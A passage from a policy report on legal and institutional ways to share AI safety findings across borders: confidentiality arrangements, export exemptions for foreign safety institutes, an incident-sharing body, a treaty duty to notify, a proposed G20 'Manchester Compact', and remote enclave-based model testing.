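An arrangement like this would remove the duty of official secrecy as an obstacle, but only for files that regulators already hold. It would not affect testers' contracts, export controls or classification, and files containing personal data would still need a lawful means of transfer out of the EU. To include institutes that test models but don't regulate them, the EU could also replace "regulatory authorities" in Article 78 with "relevant authorities", the term used in its Cyber Resilience Act.

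Developers reasonably object that a foreign government might pass their secrets to a competitor in its own country. A sharing arrangement could therefore start with the incident reports that companies already have to file, ban their use for anything but safety, and require officials to tell the developer whenever they send a report abroad.

### A standing export exemption for safety testing

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 cut off everyone outside the United States, including foreign safety institutes. A standing exemption would let named institutes continue testing when the US government restricts a model. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in 2026 that could provide the list of countries. Its members don't appear to have published who would qualify or what a partner would be allowed to do. They would have to define "trusted partners" carefully, because the US Commerce Department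 also used the phrase in June, for American organisations only.

Defence trade offers a precedent. In 2024 the US State Department stopped requiring individual licences for most trade in military goods and technology with approved organisations in Australia and the UK. Congress had required it to confirm first that both countries' export controls were comparable to American ones. The exemption excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies.

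For AI, Commerce could write an exemption that names the institutes, lets them send prompts and keep the results, and excludes model weights. It would also have to cover institute staff who are citizens of other countries, or a British institute might have to remove some of its testers. Commerce can suspend its licence exceptions without notice, so the exemption should say that a letter restricting a model applies to the named institutes only if it mentions them. Officials could still cut off the institutes' access, but only deliberately.

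The exemption would remove only the licence requirement. A developer could still refuse to provide the model, and the White House could still ask it to refuse, as it did in September.

The case for an exemption is strong for a few testers at an allied institute who send prompts over a monitored connection, and much weaker for access to weights, which a thief could keep. Officials who fear a model is dangerous might object that they need to stop all foreign access immediately and consider exceptions later, and an allied institute is also an attractive target for spies. But such testing poses far less risk than unrestricted public access, and in June the testers could have checked Amazon's bypass independently while the US government was still deciding what to do.

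### A dedicated body for sharing findings

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted on AI security priorities ranked dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

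Hurel and colleagues mention the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as a possible model. Technology companies use it to exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, so each company can find copies without receiving the video itself. A fingerprint of a jailbreak prompt would be similarly safe to send but much less useful, because an attacker can change the wording.

A new body could save time by providing named contacts, a common form and contracts that members sign in advance, but it would not remove any legal restriction. If it were in the United States, the deemed-export rule would apply to its foreign staff, and Commerce could send it an is-informed letter. An international organisation created by treaty usually has legal immunity for its files, but EU privacy law treats sending personal data to one as an export.

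The best evidence on how to design the body comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They examined American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several features seem to have helped:

- **An operator that can't punish.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no regulatory power. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to what investigators learn.
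- **Legal protection.** In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.
- **Clear thresholds.** American carmakers used vague rules to deny that defects were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw data-breach complaints fall by 13.1%.
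- **One place to report.** The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes reports of events such as chemical spills and rail accidents and forwards each to the right agency. Cybersecurity has the opposite arrangement, with at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

Aviation's confidential reporting scheme may not work as well in other industries. The American rail regulator modelled its own scheme on aviation's and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines, partly because AI companies have almost no unions to help run a scheme.

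A body for frontier AI would have one advantage over the rail scheme, since it would need perhaps a dozen members instead of hundreds. Six developers already exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum. Persuading their Chinese rivals to join would be much harder. Wei and Heim focused on harm to people and their rights and mostly left out security flaws, so their conclusions apply better to incident reports than to jailbreaks.

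An international body would depend on national ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally requires a country to have its own incident-reporting system before joining the agency's. Many countries have no such system for AI and would have little to contribute at first.

### A treaty duty to notify

According to Wei and Heim, a UN advisory group called in 2023 for a global AI incident-reporting system, and a 2025 Chinese government plan supported international mechanisms for sharing threats and responding to emergencies. Neither is a draft treaty. Governments already have binding duties to warn each other about three other dangers:

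| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Aircraft accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 | Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention |
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country | An event that meets two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, or likely to bring travel or trade limits; a few diseases always count | An accident or serious incident |
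| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment, which may take up to 48 hours | With as little delay as possible |
| What to say | The nature, time and exact place of the accident, then its cause, measurements and expected course | The public health information available, then case numbers, laboratory results and measures taken | The aircraft, operator, time, place, casualties and damage |
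| Who must be told | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and often the UN's aviation agency |

States have complied unevenly. Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the 2011 Fukushima accident, but South Korea complained that it had no warning before Japan released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from a Russian nuclear site, but Russia denied this and no country has accepted responsibility.

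The health regulations have had similar problems. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on a city website and had to ask China for details. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before the sequence became public on 11 January. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other countries responded within days by banning flights from southern Africa, which gave governments a reason to delay future warnings.

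Aviation probably has the best record for first notices, because a crashed airliner is hard to hide and the country where it was built can help explain what happened. But governments publish only around half of the final accident reports they owe, according to the airlines' trade association. Even a prompt warning may not lead to a quick enough repair. American experts joined Indonesia's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, but the same flight-control system contributed to a second crash in Ethiopia less than five months later.

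AI failures inside a company are easier to hide than radiation or a missing aircraft. A treaty should therefore include a power like the WHO's to act on unofficial reports and to require a government to reply. It could also make reporting military AI incidents voluntary, as the nuclear convention does for accidents with nuclear weapons. This exception would leave out some of the most dangerous incidents, but without it the major powers would probably refuse to sign.

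A treaty could ease more restrictions than the other proposals. Governments could agree on a short list of facts that secrecy and export rules would never block. A treaty could also help with European privacy law, because the EU's privacy regulators accept an international agreement as evidence of an important public interest if the EU or its member states have joined it. But each country would have to write these promises into its own law, and a duty on governments would not protect an independent researcher.

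Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that states would agree. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an international order shaped more by an AI arms race than by cooperation, and sees substantial barriers to binding liability rules. The nuclear convention shows that rivals can sometimes agree quickly, though it took a disaster to persuade them. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union joined the same year. Tran also thinks a sudden crisis could briefly make states more willing to cooperate, so it would help to have a text ready.

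### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact's central principle, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always retain control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's other elements.

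Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The government nevertheless plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

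The Compact would not remove any legal restriction by itself, because G20 declarations are political promises. The government doesn't appear to have published a text specifying which incidents countries would disclose, to whom or how fast. G20 members also decide by consensus, so any of them could insist on weaker wording. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025.

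On the other hand, the G20 includes China, which is not in the network of AI safety institutes. The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they may accept some form of disclosure. Singapore and Kenya belong to the network but are not G20 members in their own right, and Britain would have to invite them separately.

The Compact could be useful even without legal force if its promises were specific. Each government could name an office that can be reached day and night, and publish a list of the facts that office can already legally send within 24 hours. To write the list, officials would have to identify the legal obstacles before an emergency.

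### Testing without moving the data or the model

A recipient doesn't always need a copy of the evidence. Suppose an institute in Tokyo wants to check a dangerous finding about an American company's unreleased model. It could do so remotely:

1. The institute and the developer agree what the test should find out and the least access that would be enough.
2. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a sealed area of computer hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it. The institute uploads its test questions. If the enclave works, the institute can't copy the model and the developer can't read the questions.
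3. The hardware produces a signed digital fingerprint of the model and software inside. The institute can compare it with the fingerprint of the version that the developer later releases.
4. Named testers log in with physical security keys, and the system records what they do.
5. The test runs. Only the agreed results leave the enclave, such as a success rate, after somebody has checked them for secrets.
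6. The testers' accounts expire, and both sides delete what they no longer need.

The same method works for data. If a European developer has a million chat logs, the institute can send it a program that counts how often a certain attack appears. The developer runs the program and returns only the total, so no conversation leaves its servers.

If a model stays in one place and testers use it remotely, they have no copy to leak. Meta instead distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a full copy soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

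Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves, short-lived accounts and most of the other controls above. They held three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of giving outside testers different kinds of access to closed models. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

| What the tester can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to prompts | Jailbreaking |
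| The model's internals, to read them | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change them | Tampering, jailbreaking, harmful use, access that continues after it should end |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| The servers | Stolen login details, access that continues after it should end |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of attack, and Google supported the work. They still suggest starting with access to the model's answers alone, which is among the least risky kinds of access overall and is all that most foreign institutes need to confirm a jailbreak. The high rating for accidental exposure of test results also matters, because an enclave doesn't protect a report once somebody has downloaded it.

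Remote testing avoids some legal problems but not all of them:

- Privacy law still applies if a foreign tester can read identifiable logs, because remote viewing counts as an export. Returning only totals usually avoids this, although a total of one may identify somebody. The developer also needs a legal basis for running the analysis.
- Data-localisation rules can apply in the same way. China treats access from abroad to data stored in China as an export, and even a summary could contain "important data".
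- Export controls don't normally cover sending prompts to an American model, unless the developer has received an is-informed letter. Reading the model's weights or design would probably count as receiving technology. A tester who uploads an attack tool to a foreign server is also exporting the tool.
- Secrecy law applies if the test questions or results are classified. The enclave would then need government approval and the staff would need clearances.
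- Confidentiality duties still determine whom the tester may tell about the results.

The developer usually owns the hardware, so a sceptical government may doubt what it is shown. In 2025 researchers defeated several leading enclave designs by attaching cheap devices to a computer's memory, which requires physical access that the owner has. The two sides could use a data centre run by someone they both trust, but that would add cost and they would have to vet the operator.

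A government can also switch off remote access overnight, as the order on Fable 5 showed, but a report that has already arrived remains useful. An institute that tests remotely should therefore ask for permission to keep its prompts, scores and notes in its own country.

### Which mechanism helps with which restriction

The table assumes that governments adopt each mechanism in roughly the form described above.

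| Mechanism | Privacy law | Data localisation | Export control | Classification | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | No, senders must still remove personal data | No | Possibly, if it overrides other laws as broadly as the 2015 US Act | No | Partly, by blocking some lawsuits and antitrust claims |
| Confidentiality arrangement | No | No | No | No | Yes, for files that regulators hold |
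| Export exemption | No | No | Yes, for named institutes and limited access | No | No |
| Dedicated body | Partly, through contracts signed in advance | No | No | No | Partly, through members' agreements |
| Treaty duty to notify | Partly, by establishing a public interest | Partly, if countries change their laws | Partly, for an agreed list of facts | Partly, for an agreed list of facts | Partly, for what governments know |
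| Manchester Compact | No | No | No | No | No, unless governments follow it with new laws |
| Remote or enclave testing | Mostly, if only anonymous totals leave | Mostly, if the results are not restricted | Mostly, if testers see only the model's answers | No | Partly, because the developer reveals less |
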